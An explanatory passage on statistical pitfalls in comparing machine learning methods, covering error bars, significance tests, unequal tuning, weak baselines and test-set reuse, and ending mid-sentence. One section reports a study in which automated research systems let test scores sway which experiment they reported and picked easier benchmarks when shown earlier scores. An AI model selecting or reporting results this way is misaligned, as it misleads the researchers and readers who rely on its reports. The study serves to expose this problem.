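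Averages of a few runs are also unreliable when results do not follow the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve that most simple error bars are based on. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, on image classifiers and on models that forecast quantities such as traffic. They tested 122 of the resulting distributions and classified 71 as not normal. The departures were mostly mild in image classification, and 37 of the 39 serious ones were in forecasting.

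Forecasting models also had more bad outliers, an average of 2.8 per 100 runs compared with 1.0 for image classifiers. At that rate, a set of three forecasting runs has about an 8% chance of including an outlier, which would badly distort the average. Only the seed varied in these experiments, so the full spread may well be wider.

### Planning for a difference of a given size

Researchers can work out before an experiment whether it is large enough. Suppose the new library model really is 1.5 points better than the baseline's model. With 1,000 questions and a standard error of 1.0, the test would give a significant result only about 31% of the time. Significance would require an observed lead of at least 2.0 points, so every significant result in the new model's favour would overstate the true gain by at least a third.

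Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed. Without repeated answers it reduces to

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The variance is that of the question-by-question differences. Miller uses a variance of 1/9, close to the library's 0.105, and finds that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. The formula divides by the square of the difference, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. The library would need about 3,650 questions to detect its 1.5-point difference.

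Those numbers are for comparing two finished models. To compare the algorithms, the library also has to account for variation between runs. Even with 4,000 questions and 20 runs of each algorithm, the comparison would have only about 75% power.

### Several datasets

Janez Demšar's 2006 paper *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* is a widely used guide to comparing algorithms across datasets. For comparing two algorithms, Demšar recommended the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which treats each dataset as one observation.

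Suppose eight libraries try both methods, and the new method's leads are +3.1, +2.2, +1.5, +1.2, +0.9, −0.6, +0.4 and −0.3 points. The researcher ranks the leads by size, ignoring the signs, so that −0.3 gets rank 1 and +3.1 gets rank 8. The two losses have ranks 1 and 3, which total 4. If the methods were equally good, each rank would be as likely to belong to a loss as to a win. Of the 256 possible patterns of wins and losses, seven give the losses a total of 4 or less. Doubling this to allow for equally lopsided results the other way gives a p-value of 14/256, or 0.055, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

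With ranks, unlike an ordinary average, one dataset with an enormous lead can't decide the result alone. Ranks also keep more information than a count of wins. Counting six wins out of eight, ignoring the size of each win, would give a p-value of 0.29.

For comparing three or more algorithms, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the algorithms on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than would be expected from chance. If they do, further tests identify which pairs differ, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of pairs compared.

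In both tests, the sample size is the number of datasets, but the effective sample size is smaller if some datasets share an origin.

Berrar's figure of a 75% chance of repeating a result with a p-value of 0.01 was for a study of this kind. The reason such figures are low is easiest to see with a result exactly on the threshold of 0.05. If the true lead equals the observed one, a repeat of the study is as likely to give a smaller lead as a larger one. Any smaller lead misses the threshold, so the chance of success is 50%. Berrar concludes that p-values just below 0.05 are hardly more informative about replication than a coin flip, and says the threshold should be 0.003 or lower for a replication probability of about 0.95.

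A researcher who wants a 95% chance of replication would be unwise to rely on a p-value of 0.003 and may need a lower one. A simpler calculation, which assumes a normal distribution and again takes the observed lead as the true one, gives 73% for a p-value of 0.01, close to Berrar's figure. But it gives only 84% for 0.003 and does not reach 95% until the p-value is about 0.0003. The two methods need not agree, because Berrar derived separate formulas for particular designs to avoid some of the assumptions in earlier work of this kind. Published leads also tend to be larger than the true ones, since authors and journals prefer significant results, and this lowers the chance of replication further.

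### Error bars for language models

Language models add a source of variation that the library's classifier doesn't have. They usually generate words partly at random, so the same model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Miller divides the variance of a score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second part.

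In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Differences between questions contribute 1/12 to the variance, and randomness in the answers contributes 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds, but the reduction can still be worthwhile. In another example, with 198 questions and two models, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

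Miller advises against switching off the randomness by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls it. For true-or-false questions in the same example, a model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is the same as before (1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4), but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce any of it. Lowering the temperature may also shift the score itself.

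Related questions cause a larger problem. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Ten such questions give less information than ten unrelated ones. *Clustered standard errors* account for the correlation between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

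Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect using a school mathematics benchmark that produces many variants of each problem from a template. A small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

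Correcting this afterwards is hard with so few groups. Qiu also tried a bootstrap that redraws whole templates instead of single problems. With ten templates, its interval contained the true score only 85% of the time, because ten are too few to estimate well how much templates vary. Using earlier results on other templates to widen the interval worked better. The effect was weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, where taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

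Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to the formula behind most of these error bars. According to the central limit theorem (CLT), the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed. Miller relies on this, and it works well for thousands of questions. But some newer benchmarks are tiny because expert questions are expensive to write. If a model gets all 20 questions right on such a test, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake. The Wilson interval, a better formula for proportions, gives 84% to 100%.

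In simulations with 100 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval for one model and Bayesian intervals for comparisons, including paired ones. A Bayesian interval starts from a range of plausible accuracies and updates it with the results. Their main simulations drew the true accuracies from the same range that the Bayesian method started from, which gave that method an advantage. When the two ranges differed, it still did about as well as the usual formula, or better.

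The objection hardly matters for the library. The Wilson interval for the new model is 78.5% to 83.3%, and the usual formula gives 78.6% to 83.4%. In general, coverage of 92.5% instead of 95% is a small error compared with the 51% coverage that Qiu found when questions shared templates. But the better formulas are just as easy to use, so there is little reason to avoid them on a small test.

### Recht's objection

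The computer scientist Ben Recht thinks machine learning would be better off without most of these methods. NeurIPS has a checklist that asks authors about error bars and statistical significance, and Recht has criticized it as bureaucracy. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025), Recht argues that the field made its progress largely without significance tests, and that advice from statistical theory has often been bad. Recht also holds that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. The one rule Recht would support is a stronger norm of sharing code, data and models, because readers can download the code and judge for themselves.

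Recht mainly criticizes the use of sampling theory to make claims about data outside the sample. The criticism is strongest when the benchmark is a fixed list, such as the problems in a mathematics competition, which nobody drew at random from a larger collection. If a model solved 12 of 15 problems, we already know its score on those problems, and it is fair to ask what population an error bar around 80% is supposed to describe. Miller explicitly treats the questions as a sample from a population that is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen".

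The answer depends on the claim. If the library's researcher claims only that one model scored higher on these 1,000 questions, no error bar is necessary, because 810 is more than 795. If the claim is about next year's questions, those are a real population, although this year's questions may not represent them well. A team that runs 40 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to save money is also sampling from a real population, the full 500. In the formulas that Qiu uses, the allowance for the choice of tasks shrinks as the sample includes more of the list, and disappears when it includes the whole list.

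A claim about an algorithm needs an error bar even when the list of questions is fixed. Fixing the list removes only the error from the choice of questions. The population here is the set of models the algorithm could have produced, and training again with a new seed samples another one, just as asking a language model the same question again samples another answer. With the list fixed, more runs can make the standard error as small as the researcher likes, instead of levelling off near 1.0 as it does in the library's table. For a competition with 15 problems, it makes sense to report how much the score varies between runs and to treat an error bar for "problems like these" as a rough guess.

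Jessica Hullman (2025), in *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* and the comments below it, argues that authors rarely limit their claims to the fixed list. They write as if the new method should replace the old one, so they should tell readers how uncertain that is. Gelman (2025), in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes*, agrees with Recht that the NeurIPS checklist is absurdly detailed and that researchers focus too much on significance. But he argues that a bad checklist doesn't make statistics a set of arbitrary rules.

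Recht is probably right that systematic errors are often larger than chance errors. The standard error doesn't account for researchers spending an afternoon on the baseline and months on the new method, or for a change in what people ask the library, so the total uncertainty is at least as large as the standard error. A lead that is small compared with its standard error is weak evidence whatever the other errors are, and even a lead of five standard errors may come from an unfair comparison.

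When users try the code on their own data and for their own purposes, they provide a good test for systematic errors, but each trial is also subject to chance variation. Suppose the new method is 1.5 points better, and many users each train both methods once and test them on 1,000 questions. If the standard error of the difference is 1.5 points, about one user in six would find that the baseline scores higher.

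## Choices that tilt a comparison

More test questions and training runs reduce chance error, but they can't fix a comparison in which one method had an unfair advantage. Researchers have to decide how long to tune each method, which baseline to include, which datasets and metrics to report, when to stop training and how to turn a model's answers into a score. *Researcher freedom* means the many defensible choices of this kind, any of which can change the result. The idea comes from psychology, where it is usually called "researcher degrees of freedom".

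A researcher who tries three metrics and publishes only the one on which the new method wins is not committing fraud, as they would be if they invented a score, because the published number is true. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, call such selective reporting a questionable research practice. They accept changing a metric if researchers justify and document the change, but object to changing it because the results were disappointing. They think honest researchers can do this without noticing.

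When researchers treat the new method and the baseline unequally, they bias the result in the same direction every time. A larger experiment reduces random error, which is as likely to favour the baseline as the new method, but it only measures the biased result more precisely.

### Twenty tries against one

Suppose the library's two methods are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies across reasonable hyperparameter settings, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researcher tries 20 settings of the new method and keeps the best, but runs the baseline only once.

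A normally distributed score has a 96.6% chance of being less than 1.82 standard deviations above the average. The chance that all 20 scores are below that level is 0.966²⁰, or about 50%, so the best of the 20 has about an even chance of exceeding it. The expected value of the best score is slightly higher, at 1.87 standard deviations above the average. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, that is 1.5 points, which is the new method's entire lead in the library experiment.

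| Settings tried for the new method | Expected lead over an equally good baseline tried once | Chance that the new method leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 points | 67% |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 83% |
| 20 | 1.5 points | 95% |
| 100 | 2.0 points | 99% |

The last column doesn't depend on the scores being normally distributed. When the new method gets 20 tries and the other gets one, all 21 scores come from the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the new method has the highest score with probability 20/21.

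The expected lead is correct only if the researcher can tell which setting is really best, but validation scores are noisy. If the noise is as large as the real differences between settings, the expected lead on the test questions falls to about 1.1 points.

The researcher in this example didn't look at the test data until the end, so keeping the test set untouched doesn't prevent this problem. A significance test wouldn't reveal it either, because the tuned model really is better than the untuned one, even though its algorithm is no better.

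If both methods get 20 tries, the expected lead disappears. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) suggests guidelines that limit how much tuning researchers may do. But equal numbers of tries can still be unfair, because a method with eight hyperparameters needs more tries than a method with one, and an old method may come with settings that other people spent years refining.

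Giving both methods the same settings can make a comparison less fair. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, and found that the best settings for one could be poor for another. Copying one optimizer's settings to another therefore puts the second at a disadvantage.

### Baselines and implementations

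*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) sorts the evaluation failures described in 107 papers from across machine learning into problems of *internal validity* and *external validity*. Internal validity is whether a comparison is sound on its own benchmark, and external validity is whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems. The internal failures are differences between implementations, errors in building the test set, overfitting from test-set reuse, and inadequate baselines. The external failures include datasets and metrics that do not match the task researchers care about.

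Some of these failures are plain mistakes. For example, about 10% of the test images in CIFAR-100, a popular image benchmark, have duplicates in the training data. Researchers have more choice over baselines and implementations. Liao and colleagues cite a comparison of three published programs for the same reinforcement learning algorithm. On the simulated cheetah task, the best program averaged a reward of nearly 2,000, while another averaged 500. A researcher using that algorithm as a baseline could choose either program and accurately report it under the same name.

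Small improvements can also tilt a comparison when they accumulate on only one side. In 2018 a collection of training tricks raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, an established image classifier, by four points on ImageNet. That put it ahead of newer designs that researchers had thought were better. Anyone who compared a new design with the tricks to a ResNet-50 without them would have credited the design with their effect.

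### Datasets and metrics

Nießl and colleagues measured how far a ranking can move when nobody changes the methods at all. They started from an existing comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, tested on 18 datasets. It was a neutral study, meaning that its purpose was to compare the methods and not to promote one of them. They then varied four decisions:

- which datasets to include (all 18, or one of eight subsets with, for example, many or few patients);
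- which of two metrics to use, one that judges the predicted probabilities and one that mainly judges whether patients are in the right order of risk;
- how to fill in a score when a method failed to produce one (four ways);
- how to combine scores across datasets (four ways, including the mean, the median and the average rank).

Together these give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 combinations. Eight of the 13 methods ranked first in at least one combination, and four others ranked second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten methods ranked last or tied for last in at least one combination.

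No honest researcher would search through 288 analyses for a favourable one, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more believable process. For each method in turn, they went through the four decisions one at a time and kept whichever option ranked that method best. Eight methods reached the best rank that any combination of options could give them, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed no more than two changes.

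One method, which uses only ordinary clinical information, came first or second in about half of all combinations, so the rankings aren't arbitrary. The choice of metric and datasets affected them most, and the way of filling in missing scores affected them least. Some of the changes in rank are due to chance, because each subset had only eight to ten datasets and ranks can jump when scores barely differ. But an author who wants a particular method to win benefits from these jumps whatever their cause.

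Dehghani and colleagues found a milder effect in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of eight language tasks. They recalculated which of about 55 models came first for each of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks. Six different models came first at least once. The choice of tasks can therefore change a paper's main result, but the other 49 or so models never came first.

Authors can exploit this only where they are free to choose the tasks. The SuperGLUE benchmark has a fixed set, but research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, has no standard test. Dehghani and colleagues describe papers that use the same data but divide it differently or score it with different metrics, and in one case the ranking of two methods reversed when the metric changed. Atari games have a shared test environment, but researchers disagree about how to use it. They differ on whether a training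 game ends when the player loses one life or when the game is over, whether to test on 49 games or 57, and whether to tune the hyperparameters separately for each game or use one setting for all.

Researchers who agree on a metric can still compute it in different ways. They usually score machine translation with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Liao and colleagues report that details such as converting the text to lower case can shift the score by up to 1.8 points. On one leaderboard, the gap between first and second place was 0.14 points.

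### When to stop and how to ask

A researcher's choice of when to end an experiment can also affect which method looks better. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse during training, because researchers usually lower the learning rate towards the end and some optimizers benefit more from this than others. Someone who compares them halfway may therefore choose the one that would have finished worse.

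Researchers can also choose when to stop adding runs. Suppose two methods are equally good, and a researcher adds runs in five equal batches, tests for significance at the 5% level after each batch, and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%.

Language models add more decisions, because the researcher must choose how to put the question and how to read the answer. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, varied these choices for nine *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. One of their tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. Changing only the temperature moved a model's accuracy by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes unlikely words when the model picks the next word at random, moved it by up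 to 8 points, as did using a different computing cluster. Switching between two evaluation programs made no difference for one model and 4.5 points for another.

These are the largest effects observed, mostly on very small tests, and typical effects are smaller. These effects still matter because authors often copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper instead of measuring it again. The new method and the baseline may then also differ in temperature, prompt, answer length and software.

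### Older reversals

In several fields, a series of reported improvements mostly disappeared once researchers tuned the older methods properly. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) ran the same kind of large automated hyperparameter search on competing language model designs. The LSTM, a design from 1997, outperformed the newer ones.

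In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic and colleagues (2018) compared versions of generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images by trying to fool a second network. Most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts. The team found no evidence that any of them consistently beat an early version from 2014.

Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 recent neural network methods for recommendation and succeeded with seven. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often did better than six of them. The seventh beat those simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

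Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a program to judge how similar two images are, and papers had claimed to more than double the accuracy of older methods. In a fair comparison, the improvements were marginal. Liao and colleagues attribute much of the apparent progress to newer base networks and unequal amounts of tuning. The new papers used stronger networks than the old ones, so accuracy rose whether or not the new training method helped.

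These cases show that whole fields can be wrong about their progress, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens, because people are more likely to publish a reversal than a check that confirms the accepted view. People who recheck results also have researcher freedom. Someone who hopes to show that an old method is good enough may tune it harder than the new one.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) is a systematic review of papers that apply machine learning to the equations engineers solve to predict how liquids and gases move. Many of these papers claim that a neural network is faster than standard numerical methods. Of the 76 that claimed to beat a standard method, 60 (79%) had used a weak baseline, such as a needlessly slow solver. Some of those 60 claims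 may still be true, but the papers' evidence doesn't support them.

### Recent reversals

The pattern has continued with language models. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the usual choice. When Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer carefully, the best new ones were still faster than AdamW, but their advantage shrank as models grew, to only about 1.1 times the speed at 1.2 billion parameters. The claims overstated the speedup, though a 10% saving on an expensive training run is still worth having.

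Hochlehnert and colleagues re-evaluated published reasoning models under the same conditions, using ten seeds on the smaller tests. Several groups had used reinforcement learning to improve a small model, R1-Distill. The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on some tests. In the re-evaluation, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, compared with 28.7% for R1-Distill. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only one model, DeepScaleR, improved reliably. It scored 37.0% on AIME'24 and 30.3% on AIME'25, compared with 22.3% for R1-Distill on AIME'25.

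The verdict on Open-RS looks right, but the team judged some of the other models too harshly. It concluded that the improvements are not significant because they lie within the spread of R1-Distill's runs. That spread describes single runs, but the scores are averages of ten runs, and the standard error of such an average is about a third as large. FastCuRL, another model in the comparison, led R1-Distill by 7.6 points on AIME'24 and 4.7 on AIME'25, or about 3.7 and 2.3 standard errors on those questions. It is harder to say whether the leads would extend to other questions, because each competition has only 30.

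Other gains held up well. OpenThinker, which learned from worked solutions written by a larger model, scored 30.5% on AIME'24, compared with 12.3% for its starting model. It did about as well relative to the starting model on the following year's exam.

Also in 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the baselines in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models. One of these papers reported that a mathematics model improved by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 test after training with random rewards. The paper put the model's accuracy before this training at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model. The accuracy after training was therefore about 70%, only about six points above their measurement. Chandak and colleagues suspect that training mainly taught such models to present their answers in the format the test expected, which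 a better prompt could have achieved without training. In several of the seven papers, the trained model scored lower than the original model did when properly evaluated.

For this check, the team compared published numbers from different setups and did not rerun the trained models, which their developers had not released. Better evaluation settings might have raised the scores after training as well as before. The check therefore shows that the papers had not established their gains, though some of the gains may have been real. The choice of model also matters, because the random rewards that worked on Qwen models often failed on other families. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) connects such conflicting conclusions to how well the model and the task match.

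Researchers can also weaken a baseline by accident. The standard recipe for a reasoning model has two stages. The model first imitates worked solutions, then practises on problems with a reward for correct answers. Many papers claimed to do better by mixing the stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found that many of them used a baseline trained with a broken version of the first stage.

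The main fault was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training program. To save memory, DeepSpeed can process a batch of examples in several parts, and it should then add up the corrections from every part. From September 2024, under one common configuration, a bug let only the first part's corrections take effect. The mixed methods ran on different software, so the bug lowered only the baseline's scores. Fixing this bug and a smaller one in another program raised the first stage's average score from 48.3 to 54.0.

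With both stages working, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, while the best published score for a mixed method was 53.2. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the standard recipe led by 22.2 points. The best mixed method did better on three tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9, so it may have some use. But its developers had weakened their own baseline in another way, by training it with a learning rate ten times lower than the other groups used. With the usual settings, the mixed method's lead over the first stage alone dropped from 7.6 points to 2.1.

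The DeepSpeed bug was accidental, but researchers' freedom to decide which results to check helps explain why it lasted so long. Researchers will look for a mistake if their own method scores five points too low, but they have little reason to investigate when the baseline does, because the result looks like success.

### When software does the choosing

Automating research makes it easy to try many settings. In the earlier calculation, the best of 1,000 settings beats a single try by an expected 2.6 points. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied how two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, select which of their experiments to report.

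The team gave each system sets of five finished experiments. In the control condition, the experiments ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. In the other condition, the team reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that selects properly would ignore the test scores and choose the same experiment both times.

| | Best-validated experiment selected | Worst-validated experiment selected |
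|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2, control | 82% | 0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed | 31.5% | 49% |
| Agent Laboratory, control | 78.5% | 1% |
| Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | 43.5% | 10% |

Each row covers 200 trials. The 49% shows that the test scores influenced the selection, and in a real project that influence would favour whichever experiment scored well on the test set by chance. The 49% doesn't estimate how often such a system reports the wrong experiment, because test and validation scores rarely disagree as completely in real research as they did in these trials.

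Luo and colleagues also let The AI Scientist v2 choose among benchmarks at five difficulty levels. When the system could see the best earlier score on each benchmark, 47% of its selections were from the easiest level, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four benchmarks on the list, regardless of which ones they were.

A reader would have trouble detecting any of this from the finished paper. A language model checking for four kinds of flaw was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Both research systems date from 2025, and newer ones may select more carefully, but readers of a finished paper still can't see the experiments that its author, whether a person or a program, left out.

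### Exploration presented as confirmation

Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, think that these problems have a common source. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. *Exploratory research* looks for patterns and produces hypotheses. *Confirmatory research* tests a hypothesis that the researcher fixed in advance, together with the design of the test.
2. Most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce one of the methods.
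3. The authors of such a paper know their own method best and benefit if it wins. They have also usually tried many versions of it, often on the datasets they later report.
4. Such a comparison can suggest that the new method is better, but it can't confirm this, because the authors may have fitted the design to the method.
5. Authors and readers treat the comparison as confirmation anyway.

The conclusion is that most experimental work in machine learning is exploratory research that looks confirmatory, so people trust it more than they should.

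There is good evidence for the second premise. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) examined 115 articles that tested statistical methods, and 106 of them (92%) tested a method that the same article proposed. Only one article stated its hypotheses explicitly, and none described its research as exploratory or confirmatory. The articles came from two biostatistics journals and mostly used simulated data, so the exact figure may not hold for machine learning. Earlier surveys of studies with real data put the share testing their own new method at 78% and 83%.

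The cases above support the third premise, but the fourth is too strong as a general rule. An established benchmark fixes the data and the scoring, which leaves an author less freedom than a psychologist has when designing a new questionnaire. The size of the lead also matters. Unequal tuning might explain a lead of 1.5 points, but it can't explain how far ImageNet's error rate fell between 2010 and 2015. A large improvement on a standard benchmark can be convincing even when the method's inventors ran the comparison.

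The fifth premise is hard to test because authors rarely say which kind of research they are doing. Lange and colleagues noticed that authors often describe results as "expected" without having said beforehand what they expected. Some may have formed the expectation after seeing the results. This is called *HARKing* ("hypothesizing after the results are known"), and it can happen without any intention to deceive, because people easily forget what they used to think.

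Herrmann and colleagues complain that conferences undervalue research done only to understand how methods behave. They don't regard exploratory work as inferior, and they accept that real studies fall somewhere between pure exploration and strict confirmation. They ask for replications and for more neutral comparisons, in which people compare existing methods they know about equally well, following a plan fixed in advance. They don't want researchers to add significance tests as a routine, since a test can't correct a biased design.

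### Preregistration

*Preregistration* means publishing a dated plan for a study before collecting or looking at the data. It has become popular in psychology, where it lets readers check whether the published analysis is the one the researchers planned. In the library's case, the researcher might commit to 20 settings and five runs for each method, name the libraries that will supply questions, and choose accuracy as the metric. The researcher could still try other metrics later, but readers would know those results were exploratory.

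One objection to preregistration is that people develop methods by trying things, and a rule against this would stop them from finding anything. Lange and colleagues largely agree, since they think researchers who have just invented a method usually know too little about it to plan a confirmatory study. Preregistration makes more sense for a second study, after the inventors have stopped changing the method.

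Much of the cancer comparison's design was specified in advance, but some decisions still had to be made along the way. Nießl and colleagues then showed how much such decisions can matter. Lange and colleagues recommend that plans include fallback rules for foreseeable problems, such as a method that fails to produce a result, and that researchers publish later changes with their reasons. Researchers still have some freedom under these rules, but readers can see how they used it.

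A more serious difficulty in machine learning is that most benchmarks are public and many experiments are quick. A drug company can't know a trial's results before it enrolls any patients, but a machine learning researcher can run the whole experiment before registering the plan, so the registration date doesn't show that the plan came first. Preregistration works better with data that don't exist yet. The library's researcher could register both trained models now and test them on next month's questions.

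An honest plan can still set up an unfair comparison, because a researcher can register a weak baseline as easily as a strong one. No plan would have revealed the DeepSpeed bug either. Finding it required checking the baseline against an independent implementation, as Limozin and colleagues did.

Researchers can also handle some of this freedom without making predictions. Nießl and colleagues recommend checking how the ranking changes across reasonable choices instead of defending one. If the library's new method stays ahead under every sensible metric and selection of questions, the researcher's original choice matters much less. For analysis choices, this check takes almost no extra compute, because all 288 combinations reused existing scores, but each new tuning setting needs another training run.

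## Reused test sets and the stability of rankings

The library's researcher left the 1,000 test questions untouched until the end. If those questions become a public benchmark, other researchers will test their methods on them, adjust the methods based on the scores, and test again. *Test-set reuse* means repeatedly choosing methods by their scores on the same test data.

The winner's test score is then probably too high, for the same reason that the best validation score is, even if nobody trains on the test questions. Suppose 100 teams submit models to the library's benchmark, every model would get 80% of new questions right, and the models make unrelated mistakes. Luck typically moves each score by about 1.3 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 83%. But the winner is no better than the other 99 and will still get only 80% of new questions right. Researchers call this *overfitting*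 to the test set.

### Tries fixed in advance and tries that build on each other

The damage is limited if researchers fix all their models before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from a standard result for this case. If *k* models are tested on *n* questions, the probability that at least one score is wrong by more than ε is at most

2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives a margin of error that covers all *k* scores at once, in percentage points:

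| Models tested | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.4 | 3.0 |

The formula is conservative, and for a single model the usual confidence interval is narrower. But the margin depends on the square root of the logarithm of *k*, so it grows slowly. The margin for a million models is only about twice the margin for one.

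Researchers don't fix their models in advance, though. They see a score and use it to decide what to try next, and then the formula no longer applies. Blum and Hardt show how badly this can go with an attack on a contest whose questions have yes-or-no answers:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the kept lists give, and submit the result.

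Each list that scores above 50% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 1,000 questions, the scores would be roughly as follows:

| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Combined list |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% |

The attacker knows nothing about the subject, so the combined list would get 50% on new questions. At first, the error grows with the square root of *k* rather than the square root of log *k*.

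### The Ladder

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, defends against overfitting by dividing the test data in two. During a contest, teams see their scores on the public part. The private part decides the final ranking. Kaggle also limits how often teams can submit. None of this keeps the public scores accurate, so Blum and Hardt designed a procedure for announcing scores, which they call the Ladder:

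1. The organiser chooses a step size, such as one percentage point, and keeps a record of each team's best announced score.
2. A team submits its answers, and the organiser scores them privately.
3. If the new score beats the team's record by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest step, announces it and makes it the new record.
4. Otherwise the organiser announces the old record again.

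A team that gets its old score back learns only that the new submission was not a clear improvement, so the attacker can't sort random lists into good and bad ones. The proof that this works starts from the fact that accuracy can't go above 100%. With steps of one point, a team can see at most about 100 improvements, however often it submits. This limits the number of sequences of feedback a team could receive, and so the number of models it could build in response. The formula for models fixed in advance then applies to all of them at once.

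The guarantee is weak on small tests. For 1,000 questions and 100 submissions, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the announced best score is within about 33 percentage points of the team's best true accuracy. In practice the Ladder did much better than that. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, scores were badly inflated under Kaggle's method but only slightly inflated under the Ladder. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality contest, and the Ladder's rankings were very close to Kaggle's.

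*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small. One person can also open several accounts and collect feedback on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts, though it concludes that something like the Ladder is unavoidable. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) presents a related method that protects a wider range of analyses by letting an algorithm control what the analyst learns from the test data. Its developers offer it as an alternative to preregistration, which they consider too restrictive for complex work.

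Blum and Hardt also suggest that the Ladder may explain why overfitting is sometimes rare even without such protection. Researchers who use the test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old record are following the Ladder without knowing it. But this explanation requires researchers to ignore small gains, which many papers report.

### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to check how much of the progress was real. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, they used photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the old ones and hired online workers to check them. They then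 tested existing models on 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. Five of the ImageNet models show the pattern:

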